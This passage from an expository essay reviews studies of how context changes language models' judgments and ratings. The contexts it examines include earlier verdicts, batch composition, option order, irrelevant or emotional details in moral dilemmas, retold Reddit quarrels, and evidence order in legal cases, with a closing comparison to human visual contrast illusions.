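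There may be contrast as well as leniency. Compared with a balanced history, a mostly-"no" history raised "yes" by a further 1.2 points, and a mostly-"yes" history lowered it by 4.8. For the items that Temkit classed as ambiguous, a regression in the study implies a wider spread, with "yes" rising by about 21 points after a mostly-"no" history, 16 after a balanced one and 4 after a mostly-"yes" one. Threshold priming would predict this direction, since the items in a mostly-"no" history are mostly bad.

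The earlier verdicts may instead act as examples. They were all accurate by Temkit's standards, so a model could learn from them where the line between "yes" and "no" lies. The model's judgments shifted 5.5 points towards the prevailing verdict when it matched Temkit's label for the item, and 11.6 points away from it when it didn't. Both shifts are towards the label. Temkit describes the second as staying close to the item's own evidence, but a model that did not shift would have scored zero.

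Temkit's labels can't show whether the examples improved the model's judgment or just made it more lenient. About two thirds of the items are labelled "yes", including all the ambiguous ones, which got that label only so that a direction could be measured. Any general rise in "yes" answers therefore looks like an improvement. Results for the clearly bad items hardly changed, but a model would keep rejecting those whether it had learned from good examples or become slightly more lenient.

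The best test would vary the earlier items and their verdicts separately. Suppose a model approves a borderline piece of code half the time when it sees that code in isolation. The table shows how each explanation, taken alone, predicts the approval rate would change after four kinds of history. One of the explanations is copying, which Temkit's headline implies.

| Explanation | Bad code, rejected | Bad code, approved | Good code, approved | Good code, rejected |
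|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency after any judging | up | up | up | up |
| Contrast with the earlier code | up | up | down | down |
| Copying the verdicts | down | up | up | down |
| Verdicts as examples | little change | up | little change | down |

Temkit's histories correspond roughly to the first and third columns, and "yes" became more likely in both, which rules out copying as the main effect. Leniency would explain the result, with or without contrast. Learning from examples would explain it only if the models were too strict to begin with. That is plausible for code, where the two models with published probabilities approved only 13–14% in isolation. Testing histories like those in the second and fourth columns would decide between these explanations, though models may react oddly to histories full of obvious mistakes.

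A simpler possibility is that a history makes the word "yes" more likely, whatever it means. Temkit asked the same two models "Should this code be rejected?", so that "yes" meant rejection. Leniency would then produce more "no" answers, while a preference for the word "yes" would still produce more "yes" answers. The published comparison gives only the ratio of the shifts' sizes, not their direction, but the released data include the 1,260 responses, so anyone can check the direction.

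### Where the verdicts stand, and in what order

Temkit also tested whether the position of one-sided verdicts matters. GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B judged code after 50 turns, five of them biased towards "no" and the rest balanced. The average scores were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38 when the five biased turns were at the start, at the end and spread throughout, respectively. Temkit concludes that five biased turns are enough to pull later judgments, wherever they are.

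However, the same models' scores average −0.375 after 50 balanced turns with no one-sided turns added, so the five one-sided turns seem to have had no effect. If so, their position couldn't matter either. All four results would be explained if models become more lenient after any judging.

In another test, three small models each judged 21 items in turn in a single conversation, so their earlier answers were in the context when they judged later items. The items were either sorted from clearly good through ambiguous to clearly bad, or arranged with good and bad ones interleaved. In the sorted order, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by the fourteenth position, while the interleaved order showed no such trend.

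This isn't evidence that sorting creates a bias. As Temkit admits, a judge that ignored the history would also reject more items towards the end of a list sorted from good to bad. The average shift from isolated judgments was larger in the interleaved order (−0.116) than in the sorted one (−0.015, not significantly different from zero). Interleaving may still be sensible for other reasons, but this experiment doesn't show that it brings verdicts closer to the isolated ones.

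### When the item changes too

In all these experiments, the text being judged stayed the same. When models revise their answers after a discussion, the text changes too, so we have to separate that change from the judge's reaction to the discussion.

This takes three ratings. Suppose a judge gives the original answer a 4 and the revised answer a 2, both without seeing the discussion, and then gives the revised answer a 3 after seeing it:

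3 − 4 = (2 − 4) + (3 − 2)

The overall change is −1. The answer itself got worse by 2 points, and the judge's reaction to the discussion hid half of that.

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* applies this design to four open-weight models and 500 questions from each of three tests. Wrong views from the six named people worsened the second answers more than correct views improved them. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the average probability that an answer supported a chosen wrong claim was 14% when the model answered again without reading any views, 9% after it read six correct views, and 33% after it read six wrong ones. On the other two tests, wrong views more than doubled this probability, while correct views lowered it by about one percentage point or less.

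Seeing the views shifted the six judges' ratings in opposite directions. On TruthfulQA, correct views multiplied Mistral-7B's odds of giving a rating above any given level by 1.9, and wrong views divided them by 1.9. Four judges did the reverse, with wrong views multiplying the odds by about 1.4 for Gemma-2-9B, 1.3 for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.2 for GPT-5.4-mini and 1.1 for GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-7B showed no clear effect on TruthfulQA, but its ratings shifted in the same direction as Mistral's on the other two tests. An experimenter who showed the judge the discussion would therefore overestimate the damage from wrong views with Mistral and underestimate it with Gemma.

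The results don't show that Mistral follows the crowd or that Gemma resists it. After six wrong views, some answers repeat the wrong claim and others contradict it. A judge that trusted the six people would rate the first group higher and the second lower, so its average rating could move either way. The researchers note that their statistical model doesn't account for whether an answer agrees with the views. Splitting the ratings by agreement would show which judges follow the views.

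The statistical model also has no term for a judge that becomes more lenient or stricter whenever it sees any discussion, right or wrong. Temkit's results make that shift one of the first things to look for. The condition with three correct and three wrong views could reveal it, because the judges also rated those answers without the views.

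## Is the judgment of an item alone the model's real judgment?

Many of the comparisons so far started from the verdict on an item alone, but that verdict also depends on context. Isolation removes only the visible surroundings. The prompt still contains an instruction and a scale, which the model has to interpret. If a prompt asks for a mark out of ten for an essay without giving the writer's age, the model has to rate the essay against some idea of what essays are usually like, which it can only have got from its training data. A 7 in isolation is therefore also a comparison with an unstated standard, which is a reason not to treat it as the model's real judgment and every other verdict as a distortion of it.

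### Winning £1, alone and in a list

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Joseph Marks and Marius Vollberg asked models how they would feel if they won or lost between £0.20 and £12 in a game of chance, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). The answers show how a model converts sums of money into ratings of happiness. Because the sums are exact, we can see how the ratings change with the amount. The ratings are not evidence that models feel anything, and Marks and Vollberg don't claim that they are.

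Two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5-nano, did the task in all three conditions described earlier: with each sum alone in a fresh prompt, with one sum at a time and the model's earlier answers in view, and with all 40 wins and losses in one list. Each condition had 30 runs. Marks and Vollberg then fitted a curve to the ratings, separately for wins and losses:

rating = β × (sum in pounds)^ρ

Ratings for losses are negative. β is the size of the rating for £1, and the exponent ρ shows how quickly that size grows with the amount. Ten times the money gets ten times the rating if ρ is 1, about 8.9 times if ρ is 0.95, and only 10^0.2, or about 1.6 times, if ρ is 0.2. The table's ratings for £10 are calculated from the published curves.

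| Model and condition | ρ for wins | ρ for losses | Win £1 | Lose £1 | Win £10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, alone | 0.20 | 0.17 | 18.4 | −15.3 | 29 |
| Kimi K2.5, earlier answers in view | 0.56 | 0.53 | 11.0 | −12.5 | 40 |
| Kimi K2.5, one list | 0.96 | 0.87 | 4.6 | −5.9 | 42 |
| GPT-5-nano, alone | 0.16 | 0.17 | 26.7 | −23.0 | 39 |
| GPT-5-nano, earlier answers in view | 0.34 | 0.45 | 20.8 | −16.2 | 46 |
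| GPT-5-nano, one list | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.6 | −1.6 | 15 |

The more the models could compare, the closer their ratings came to being proportional to the money. The list lowered Kimi's rating of a £1 win from 18 to 5 but raised its rating of a £10 win from 29 to 42, so it changed the spacing of the ratings rather than shifting them all in one direction. A second experiment, in which the models rated percentage moves in a share price, showed the same pattern, with exponents of 0.26–0.43 when each move was rated alone, 0.52–0.68 with earlier answers in view, and 0.98–0.99 in a list.

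Seven other models rated the sums only in isolation, and their exponents were also low (0.37 at most). GPT-4o-mini was the most extreme. Its fitted curve gives a 20 pence win about 46 out of a possible 50, so a £12 win can score at most about 4 points higher.

The list format alone could have led the models to spread their ratings. The list prompt also contained sample ratings of 20, −15 and 8, which the isolated prompt didn't. Marks and Vollberg therefore rely on the condition with earlier answers in view, which kept the isolated prompt's question and single-number answer. The exponents rose there too, so the answer format can't be the whole explanation. But these middle values are averages over very different runs, some with ratings nearly proportional to the money and others where almost any win got the same high rating.

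The two models' lists also differ more than their exponents suggest. In 25 of its 30 lists, GPT-5-nano wrote the sum itself, rounded to a whole number, so winning £12 got a 12 and losing £12 got a −12. Kimi's fitted curve gives the largest win, £12, a 50, which is the top of the scale. If the list had gone up to £100 and each model had kept to its rule, GPT-5-nano would still have given £12 a 12, while Kimi would have given it a 6. Only Kimi's rule rates the sums relative to one another, much as the range principle does. GPT-5-nano may have treated the list as a request to convert amounts into numbers. Both models' ratings were consistent with the money in a list, but they didn't reflect most of what the question asked, which was how the outcome would feel.

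This happened even though the prompt told the models to treat each trial as a "separate, independent scenario".

Ratings of wins and losses also became more alike in context. In isolation, eight of the nine models rated a £1 win more strongly than a £1 loss. The exception, Llama 3.1 70B, rated losses more strongly below about £2 and wins more strongly above it. Gemini 3 Flash put wins of £6 or more at the top of the scale but the corresponding losses only about halfway down. GPT-5-nano's gap disappeared in the list. With earlier answers in view, it remained at £1 but reversed above about £10. Kimi's gap was no longer significant with earlier answers in view and reversed slightly in the list. In the share-price experiment, both models showed the gap only in isolation.

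The stronger ratings for wins may come from the training data. Positive emotion words are more common than negative ones in many languages, so a model that learned about winning from text might describe wins in stronger terms. Another possible cause is the later training that makes models agreeable, but Llama 3.1 405B showed the same gap without that training. Marks and Vollberg treat this result as preliminary because they tested that model earlier and with a slightly different prompt. If the training data does explain the gap, context from outside the prompt influenced even the isolated rating.

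### Can choices show which rating is the real one?

One way to settle this would be to check which ratings match the model's choices. Suppose it must choose between a certain £5 and a coin toss for £12 or nothing, which is worth £6 on average. Kimi's isolated ratings are about 30 for winning £12 and 25 for winning £5, so they favour the certain £5, since half of 30 is 15. Its list ratings are 50 and 22, so they favour the coin toss, since half of 50 is 25.

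When Marks and Vollberg gave Kimi such choices one at a time, it took the gamble in 94% of the trials where the gamble was worth more on average and in 10% of those where it was worth less. Of the other eight models, four followed the average value at least as closely as Kimi did, and four followed it less closely. The choices of Kimi and the first four therefore look like the list ratings, not the isolated ones. The stronger weight on wins had also largely disappeared.

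A choice is itself a comparison between at least two outcomes, so we should expect choices to resemble the list ratings, where the model could also compare. That resemblance doesn't make the list ratings more authentic. Marks and Vollberg make this point themselves and decline to conclude that the models rate and choose by different values.

A stricter test checks whether a model's ratings help predict its choices in the same conversation. In the first experiment, Kimi's ratings predicted its choices better than formulas based on money and fitted to all runs together, but slightly worse than money formulas that were allowed to vary between runs. In the share-price experiment, Kimi's ratings had no significant advantage even over the simpler formulas. GPT-5-nano's ratings didn't help in either experiment. Kimi also followed the average value less closely when it could see its earlier answers,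 taking 74% of the better gambles and 26% of the worse ones. Because the choices also changed with context, they can't serve as a fixed standard for judging the ratings.

### Ties when a model grades alone

GPT-4o-mini gave nearly the same rating to 20 pence and to £12. Larger models similarly gave many comments the same rating when they judged harm one comment at a time. The four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters that Xie and Alanwar tested put 36–52% of all comments on the second-highest of five levels, compared with 21–39% when they rated comments in batches.

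These ties are why AUROC on harm was 0.011 to 0.057 higher in batches. A tied pair counts as half right, so a model that spreads its ratings more widely across the levels can score higher without any new information. The increase was clearly larger than chance would explain for three of the four models and barely larger for Qwen3-14B.

The effect of batching mostly disappears if we use the model's probabilities instead of the digit it writes. Suppose the model writes a 3, on a scale from 0 to 4, for both a harmful and a harmless comment. For the harmful one, it puts 70% on 3 and 30% on 4, which averages 3.3. For the harmless one, it puts 70% on 3 and 30% on 2, which averages 2.7. The averages correctly rank the harmful comment higher, even though the written digits are the same. When Xie and Alanwar used these averages, batching changed AUROC on harm by only −0.011 to +0.012.

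The larger models could therefore tell the comments apart about as well in isolation as in batches, but the written digit didn't show it. "The isolated judgment" can mean either the digit or the probabilities behind it, and the conclusion about whether the neighbours helped depends on which is meant. It isn't known whether GPT-4o-mini's probabilities also separate 20 pence from £12, since Marks and Vollberg analysed only the written ratings.

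### What a direct comparison adds and distorts

Another way to break ties is to show the model two items and ask which is better. This forces it to use small differences that a coarse scale would hide, and some researchers prefer it because they expect comparisons to be more consistent than separate scores. But one item has to come first, and the order may affect the model's choice.

In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) asked three older models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, to choose the stronger of two CVs or the better of two wall colours for a child's room. The items came in four tiers of quality, and both items in a pair came from the same tier. At temperature zero, each model chose the same position at least 98% of the time within each colour tier, whichever colour was there.

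These figures don't show how common order effects are, because Yin and colleagues chose pairs of colours in which the model didn't consistently prefer one, and order is most likely to decide the choice in those pairs. They wanted to know whether position only breaks a tie or overrides a preference.

Repeating the question at temperature zero can't answer this. If a model always picks the first option, each colour wins half the time over the two orders, and it looks as if the model has no preference. At a higher temperature the answers vary, which can bring out a small difference. Yin and colleagues explain this with an invented example. Suppose colour A is worth 5.0 to a model, colour B is worth 5.1, and whichever comes first gets a bonus of 0.2:

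| Order | Value of A | Value of B | Choice without noise | Chance of B with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 5.2 | 5.1 | A | 37.5% |
| B first | 5.0 | 5.3 | B | 87.5% |

The noise is a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4, added to the first option. Averaged over both orders, B wins 62.5% of the time. The model prefers B, but the bonus for coming first is twice as large as the difference between the colours, so without noise the model's choices never show that preference.

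Yin and colleagues call a preference *robust* if the model makes the same choice in both orders at temperature zero and still favours that option at temperature one. A preference is *fragile* if the order determines the choice at temperature zero but one option wins more often at temperature one, averaged over both orders. If neither option wins more often, they call the model *indifferent*. In eight of the twelve combinations of model and colour tier, one colour won significantly more often at temperature one. Chance would produce about one such result in twelve. The results for CVs were similar, and in one case a model chose one CV 1.5 times as often as the other. So the order did override preferences, at least in this sense.

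Whether a model appears to have a fragile preference or none depends partly on the number of trials. A model that chooses one colour 52% of the time would probably look indifferent after 100 trials, but after 10,000 the same rate would be clear evidence of a preference. The size of a preference is therefore more informative than its category. If the true split is 52 to 48, letting the order of the options decide makes very little difference, but if it is 60 to 40, the model more often ends up with an option it would otherwise rank lower.

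The favoured position also depended on the quality of the options. All three models tended to pick the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones, though they switched at different quality tiers. Yin and colleagues suggest that a model may compare each option with a reference point from its training data, and that coming first may exaggerate how far an option is above or below that point. This conjecture doesn't obviously explain the results with three options, where GPT-4o-mini sometimes favoured the middle one. At temperature zero, it chose the middle colour every time in the second-lowest tier. But if models do use such a reference point, even a direct comparison between two items depends on a third standard that the experimenter can't see.

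Order also had a larger effect than gender, a better-known source of bias. When GPT-4o-mini chose between a man's and a woman's CV, it picked the woman's in 54.8% of cases and the CV in its favoured position in 92.8%.

An earlier study looked for an effect of order in a task that involved no choice. In 1978, Tversky and Gati had reported that people find North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea.

 

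Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, asked eight models to rate the similarity of 21 pairs of countries from 0 to 20. They presented each pair in both orders, using separate prompts. They tested each model with three wordings and four temperatures, for a total of 96 settings.

The paper reports nine settings with a human-like asymmetry, but its table lists eight. At a 5% significance level, about five of the 96 tests would show one by chance, so this is weak evidence of any effect, and most settings showed no significant difference. When both orders were in one prompt, GPT-4 and the two Llama 3 models always gave the same score twice. Seeing both questions could have made the models consistent, or they may have only repeated the first number.

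### Which judgment should count?

The best reason to make the isolated judgment the standard is that every item can be judged on equal terms. The model sees each student's answer with the same text around it, and anyone who reruns the prompt should get the same verdict, apart from noise. Any other context requires someone to decide what else to put in the prompt, such as which other answers to include.

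Judging every item alone is fair because the items are judged on equal terms, but that doesn't make the verdict the model's true opinion. Xie and Alanwar compared isolated verdicts with the majority verdict from thirteen random batches, after the threshold adjustment described earlier. For the five smaller models, the isolated verdict differed from the majority on 10.4% of items, and the verdict from one further batch differed from such a majority on 11.0%. If the batched verdicts were scattered around the isolated one, the isolated verdict should have agreed with the majority much more often than a single batch did, but it agreed about as often. The isolated verdict also depended on the wording of its prompt. Rewording that prompt changed the rate of disagreement with the majority of fifteen batches by between −4.5 and +1.7 percentage points, depending on the model and task.

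This suggests using the average over many contexts instead. Any single prompt has accidental features, and averaging lets them cancel out. In the colour experiment, neither order revealed the fragile preferences at temperature zero, but an average over both orders at a higher temperature did. The average can also settle quickly. In Xie and Alanwar's data, the share of items whose majority verdict differed from the isolated verdict changed by at most 0.7 points when the number of batches rose from nine to fifteen.

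It is hard to decide which contexts to average over. Suppose a model flags a comment 70% of the time in mostly harmless batches and 30% of the time in mostly harmful ones. On a platform where nine in ten batches are mostly harmless, it flags the comment 66% of the time on average. If only two in ten batches are mostly harmless, the average is 38%. The majority verdict changes from "flag" to "keep", although the model, the instruction and the comment are the same. The average therefore reflects the platform's mix of batches as well as the model.

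An average can also misrepresent individual runs. When the models rated sums of money with their earlier answers in view, the ratings were nearly proportional to the sums in some runs and nearly flat in others. A curve halfway between them would describe few actual runs, and adding more runs would make it more precise but not more typical.

There may be no single underlying judgment to find. Marks and Vollberg lean toward this view, suggesting that the models construct a value when asked rather than look up a stored one, as psychologists have long argued people do for many preferences. Their strongest evidence is that the isolated ratings and the list ratings each follow a regular pattern. If one were just a noisy version of the other, repeating the question would bring them together, but here the difference would remain.

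However, the regular patterns could also arise because the model was answering a different question in each condition. If GPT-5-nano took the list as a request to copy out amounts, its list ratings are weak evidence of how it values money, and the gap between the two conditions doesn't show that its values changed. Much also stays the same across contexts. In every run, wins averaged zero or above and losses averaged zero or below. Changing the surrounding items changed few decisions about star ratings, and Trhlik and colleagues found that models ranked outcomes in almost the same order whatever they were writing. A model that made up every judgment from scratch would be unlikely to show this much agreement.

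The third position therefore seems right only in a weaker form. These models judge fairly consistently which of two clearly different items is better, but not how much better it is or which side of a threshold a borderline item falls on. For example, the prompt hardly changes the answer to whether winning £12 would be better than winning £1, but when asked how many times better, Kimi answered about 1.6 in isolation and about 11 in a list.

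## When should a judgment change with context?

Suppose a model is asked whether to kill a gang's leader when that is the only way to save the gang's hostages. One version of the prompt adds that the killing could also prevent further crimes by the gang. This is a new reason for the act, so a model that becomes more willing to approve it may be reasoning well. Another version lists an unrelated massacre alongside the case, as a second item to judge. The massacre has no bearing on the gang or the hostages, so a model that judges the killing less harshly because of it has made a mistake.

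Added text can be relevant or irrelevant wherever it appears in the prompt. A remark about the weather can appear in a case description and still be irrelevant, while the message that a comment replies to is outside the comment but can change its meaning. An isolated judgment leaves out both kinds of context, which is one more reason not to treat it as the standard for every task.

### Consequences, emotions and relationships

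Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas like the hostage case, in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule such as "Do not kill". GPT-4o wrote up to three variations of each dilemma, all designed to favour breaking the rule. The researchers measured how much each variation changed the model's choices:

shift = p(rule-breaking action | variation) − p(rule-breaking action | original)

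If a model chooses to kill the leader in 30% of its answers to the original and 42% of its answers to a variation, the shift is 12 percentage points. Each model answered every version 60 times in separate sessions, with three wordings of the question and the two actions listed in both orders. For comparison, 132 people judged 20 of the dilemmas, and each person saw only one version of each.

| Variation | Change to the hostage case | Dilemmas | Shift in people | Shift in models |
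|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | The killing could prevent deaths and further crimes | 269 | 8 points | 10 points |
| Emotion | A recording carries the hostages' terrified screams | 138 | 11 points | 6 points |
| Relationship | The hostages are your family | 178 | 12 points | 5 points |

The model figures are averages over the 108 dilemmas that have all three variations, calculated from the published averages for each developer. Models that kept strictly to the rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others.

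Sauter and Schirmer conclude that most models respond most strongly to consequences, while people respond more to emotions and relationships. The claim about people is uncertain, because the 95% intervals for people's three shifts (4–13, 4–18 and 5–19 points) overlap almost completely. The participants were mostly young Europeans and were told to follow their first intuition, which may have favoured emotion over calculation.

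Models and people can also shift by similar amounts on average but differ on individual dilemmas. For each model and variation, Sauter and Schirmer correlated the model's shifts with people's across the 20 dilemmas. With so few dilemmas, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be distinguishable from chance, and only 6 of the 66 correlations did.

Some models reacted far more strongly than people did. In one dilemma, the choice is whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform. When the text spelled out the harm that a ban would prevent, people's choices shifted moderately, while some models went from never choosing the ban to always choosing it. Mentioning "sleepless nights and anxiety" had the same effect on some GPT-4 and Claude models.

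In other cases, models' judgments hardly changed when people's did. Most models didn't react to a vivid description of a patient's agony in a case of assisted death. They also barely responded to any variation of a dilemma with a military order to stand down while civilians were in danger. Sauter and Schirmer suspect that safety and instruction-following training explain this, but they didn't test it.

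People's reactions aren't necessarily right, though. Preventing further crimes is a new fact, which can be a reason to change a judgment. The screams add little information, since anyone would expect hostages to be terrified, so a judgment that shifts when they are mentioned may reflect a weakness that people and models share. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether it should matter that the hostages are your family, and the answer may differ for a parent and a police officer.

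The experiment also has no versions with irrelevant changes, as Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge, so a model that became more permissive after any added detail would look sensitive to reasons. Added length can't explain the effect of relationships, because those versions are about as long as the originals, but it could explain some of the other two effects.

### Irrelevant additions

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) is the closest test of the unrelated massacre case. It adds morally irrelevant texts and pictures, 60 in all, to moral questions. These distractors can shift models' judgments by over 30%, and negative ones are especially likely to lead to immoral choices. We would expect this result if a terrible event makes a wrong act look milder by contrast, but also if upsetting material simply makes a model more hostile.

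*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tested whether eight models named the same morally relevant features in 1,000 cases before and after three kinds of irrelevant change. The models often listed a different number of features after a change, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. This result is compatible with the previous one, though the two seem to conflict, because a model can recognise the same features and weigh them differently. For example, a model could list "kills one person" and "saves the hostages" and reach either verdict.

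Simple rewording seems to have little effect on recent models' judgments. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten pairs of dilemmas that differed only in wording. Each model gave both versions the same verdict in at least nine of the ten pairs, with or without extra reasoning.

Madur also varied personal details in ten other dilemmas. DeepSeek-V3.1's verdict changed with these details in three of the ten without extra reasoning, and in one with extra reasoning. Ten dilemmas are too few for a reliable rate. Not every such change is a bias, since the details included criminal history as well as race and religion, and a criminal record can be a good reason to decide differently about parole.

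### The same quarrel told differently

On the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, people ask strangers whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 posts from early 2025 and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each one in eleven ways. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then either blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or gave no verdict. A verdict counts as flipped if it differs from the model's most common verdict across three runs on the original post.

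| Rewrite | What it changes | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Change a trivial detail | surface | 6.9% |
| Remove one sentence | surface | 7.9% |
| Add an irrelevant sentence | surface | 8.1% |
| Retell in the first person, without the forum's language | way of telling | 21.3% |
| Retell in the third person | way of telling | 27.3% |
| Narrator expresses self-doubt | narrator's view of the case | 10.5% |
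| Narrator justifies the behaviour | narrator's view of the case | 11.0% |
| Others support the narrator | other people's views | 9.1% |
| Others criticise the narrator | other people's views | 11.6% |
| Other party has done this before | possible evidence | 10.6% |
| Narrator has done this before | possible evidence | 12.1% |

The surface edits probably have a small effect on verdicts beyond noise. The researchers attribute the surface flips to noise, because a model's three runs on the original post disagreed in 8.3% of cases. But a flip means that one new run differs from the majority of the original three, and noise causes that less often than it causes a disagreement among three runs. If only two verdicts are possible, the comparable noise rate is between a third and two thirds of 8.3%, or about 3–6%. Some of these edits also removed relevant facts. In a post about body image, the deleted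 sentence gave the narrator's age, height and weight, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict.

The two retellings had a much larger effect, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute mainly to point of view. However, the original posts were also in the first person. The first-person retelling kept that point of view and dropped the forum's language, yet 21.3% of verdicts flipped. Switching to the third person raised the share by only six percentage points.

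The instructions may explain part of the effect, since the researchers adapted them for each version's format. Models are very sensitive to changes in instructions. In a sample of 100 original posts, 22.8% of verdicts changed when the researchers asked for the explanation before the verdict, although the sample had a larger share of contested cases than the full set.

Alternatively, the models may have recognised the forum and applied its standards. On the original posts, they blamed the other party more than half the time, and the retellings moved their verdicts towards blaming everyone or no one. The forum's standards are relevant if the user wants its opinion, but someone who wants general advice has no reason to accept them.

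Across all posts, self-justification by the narrator raised the share of verdicts against him or her by 1.9 percentage points. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. When the rewrite replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him. He treated his girlfriend the same way in both versions, so his confidence shouldn't affect the judgment of who was at fault, though it could reasonably affect a prediction of whether he would do it again.

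### The order of the evidence

A court should reach the same verdict whether it hears the incriminating or the exonerating evidence first. Suppose that guilt and innocence start out equally likely, that the incriminating evidence multiplies the odds of guilt by 4, and that the exonerating evidence halves them. The order makes no difference to the result:

1 × 4 × ½ = 1 × ½ × 4 = 2

Either way, guilt ends up twice as likely as innocence.

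In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) tested this with six simplified Polish criminal cases. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rated the defendant's guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In some trials the models gave only a final rating, and in others they also gave one after the first half of the evidence. Each model completed 720 trials with the basic prompt. An earlier study had collected 715 final ratings of the same cases from Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople.

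| Who rated, and how often | Mean final rating, exonerating evidence last | Mean final rating, incriminating evidence last |
|---|---|---|
| People, once | 4.54 | 5.38 |
| People, twice | 4.00 | 5.77 |
| GPT-4o, once | 3.54 | 4.77 |
| GPT-4o, twice | 4.24 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2, once | 4.79 | 5.02 |
| GPT-5.2, twice | 4.75 | 5.35 |

People and both models gave more weight to whatever evidence came last. The effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o, but it remained clear after the researchers adjusted for differences between the cases. Reversing the order of the evidence also changes how far each part is from the question, so the experiment can't separate the effect of order from that of position in the prompt.

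The intermediate rating gave people no new information either, but it strengthened the effect of the later evidence, lowering their final rating when the exonerating evidence came last and raising it when the incriminating evidence came last. It raised GPT-4o's final rating in both orders, by 0.70 and 1.27 points. It affected GPT-5.2's final rating mainly when the incriminating evidence came last.

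Bessis and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have anchored on its own first rating. This could explain why the final rating rose when the incriminating evidence came first, since the first rating was probably high. But when the exonerating evidence came first, the first rating was probably low and should have pulled the final one down, so anchoring alone can't explain both increases. The researchers propose replacing the first rating with a question unrelated to guilt, which would show whether any extra answer raises the final rating.

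Three other prompts did little to help. One cast the model as a legal expert, one told it to reason carefully, and one told it to be ready to justify its rating. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced its order effect of about 1.5 points by 0.32. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased its order effect by 0.39 points. No prompt removed the effect in either model.

In a real trial, the order of the evidence can be informative, for example if lawyers tend to save their strongest evidence for last. Here the experimenters chose the order at random, so a judge who knew that would have no reason to consider it.

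### Would a competent judge accept the difference as a reason?

The same question can serve as a general test. An evaluator describes the difference between the two versions in a sentence, without revealing the model's verdicts, and asks people who know the task whether that difference is a reason to judge the item differently, and in which direction. The evaluator hides the verdicts because people easily find reasons for a result they already know.

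If the judges reject the difference as a reason to change the verdict, any change in the model's verdict beyond noise is an error. If they accept it and agree on the direction of the change, a model that doesn't react may also be making an error. Judges would reject the order of the evidence and the unrelated massacre as reasons, and would accept the prevention of further crimes. They would probably disagree about the family relationship, and a study could then report how much the model's verdict shifted but not whether the shift was right.

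When essays are graded on a curve, each grade should depend on the whole class, not just on the essays that share a prompt. Suppose the top fifth of a class of 100 gets an A. An essay that ranks 15th in the class deserves one, even if it ranks only eighth among the 25 essays in its prompt. A teacher would accept that many classmates did better as a reason for a lower grade, but not that the essay happened to share a prompt with the best ones.

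Local norms are harder to apply because the model may have to infer them. A forum for boxing fans may tolerate insults that a forum for bereaved parents would not, and a moderator would accept that difference as a reason to judge the same comment differently. But the other comments in the queue are poor evidence of the norm. If trolls flood the bereavement forum with abuse, the average comment gets worse, but the parents' standards stay the same. A model that inferred the norm from the queue would become more lenient during the attack.

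A comment's thread can contain both relevant and irrelevant context. A moderator needs to see the post that a comment replies to, because "You're dead" can be banter or a threat depending on that post. But the moderator should not keep a comment just because another one in the thread is worse.

Pile-ons are less clear. A moderator might let a single "what an idiot" stand but remove the fiftieth such comment aimed at the same teenager within an hour. The wording is the same, but the 49 earlier comments change how the fiftieth affects the teenager. If those 49 had insulted 49 other people, they would give the moderator no reason to treat the fiftieth differently.

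## How far does the comparison with human perception hold?

A grey square looks lighter on a black background than on a white one, an effect vision scientists call *simultaneous contrast*. Similarly, GPT-4o rated search passages lower after better ones, but this resemblance alone doesn't show that models and people judge in the same way. We can test part of the comparison directly with models that accept pictures. Ratings of texts are harder to compare, partly because people's ratings shift in both directions.

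### Why the grey square changes

The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on both the surface and the lamp. Under a lamp of 1,000 units, grey paper that reflects 40% of the light sends 400 units to the eye, and white paper that reflects 80% sends 800. Under a lamp of 100 units, they send 40 and 80. The white paper sends twice as much light as the grey under both lamps, so a visual system that relies on ratios sees the same grey each time. *Illusions in Humans and AI*, a survey by Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), describes human vision as interpreting colour and brightness relative to their surroundings, which keeps the appearance of things stable when the lighting changes.

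The same habit misleads us when the backgrounds differ. A square that sends 40 units is twice as bright as a background of 20 and half as bright as a background of 80.

Part of the effect may arise in the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Many nerve cells there each respond to one small area of the scene, called their *receptive field*. Light in the centre of this area excites the cell, and light in the surrounding ring inhibits it. If a cell's response is the light in the centre minus half the light in the ring, then at the edge of the grey square it would be as high as 40 − 10 = 30 on the dark background and as low as 40 − 40 = 0 on the bright one.

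This can't be the whole explanation. In White's effect, grey bars replace parts of black and white stripes. The bars on the black stripes have white along their long sides, so they should look darker, but they look lighter. Yang and colleagues also cite the way people interpret shadows and solid objects to explain an illusion in which a shadow falls across a chessboard. Perception can also shift towards the surroundings, which is called assimilation. In the Munker–White illusion, for example, identical spheres seem to take on the tint of the coloured stripes drawn across them.

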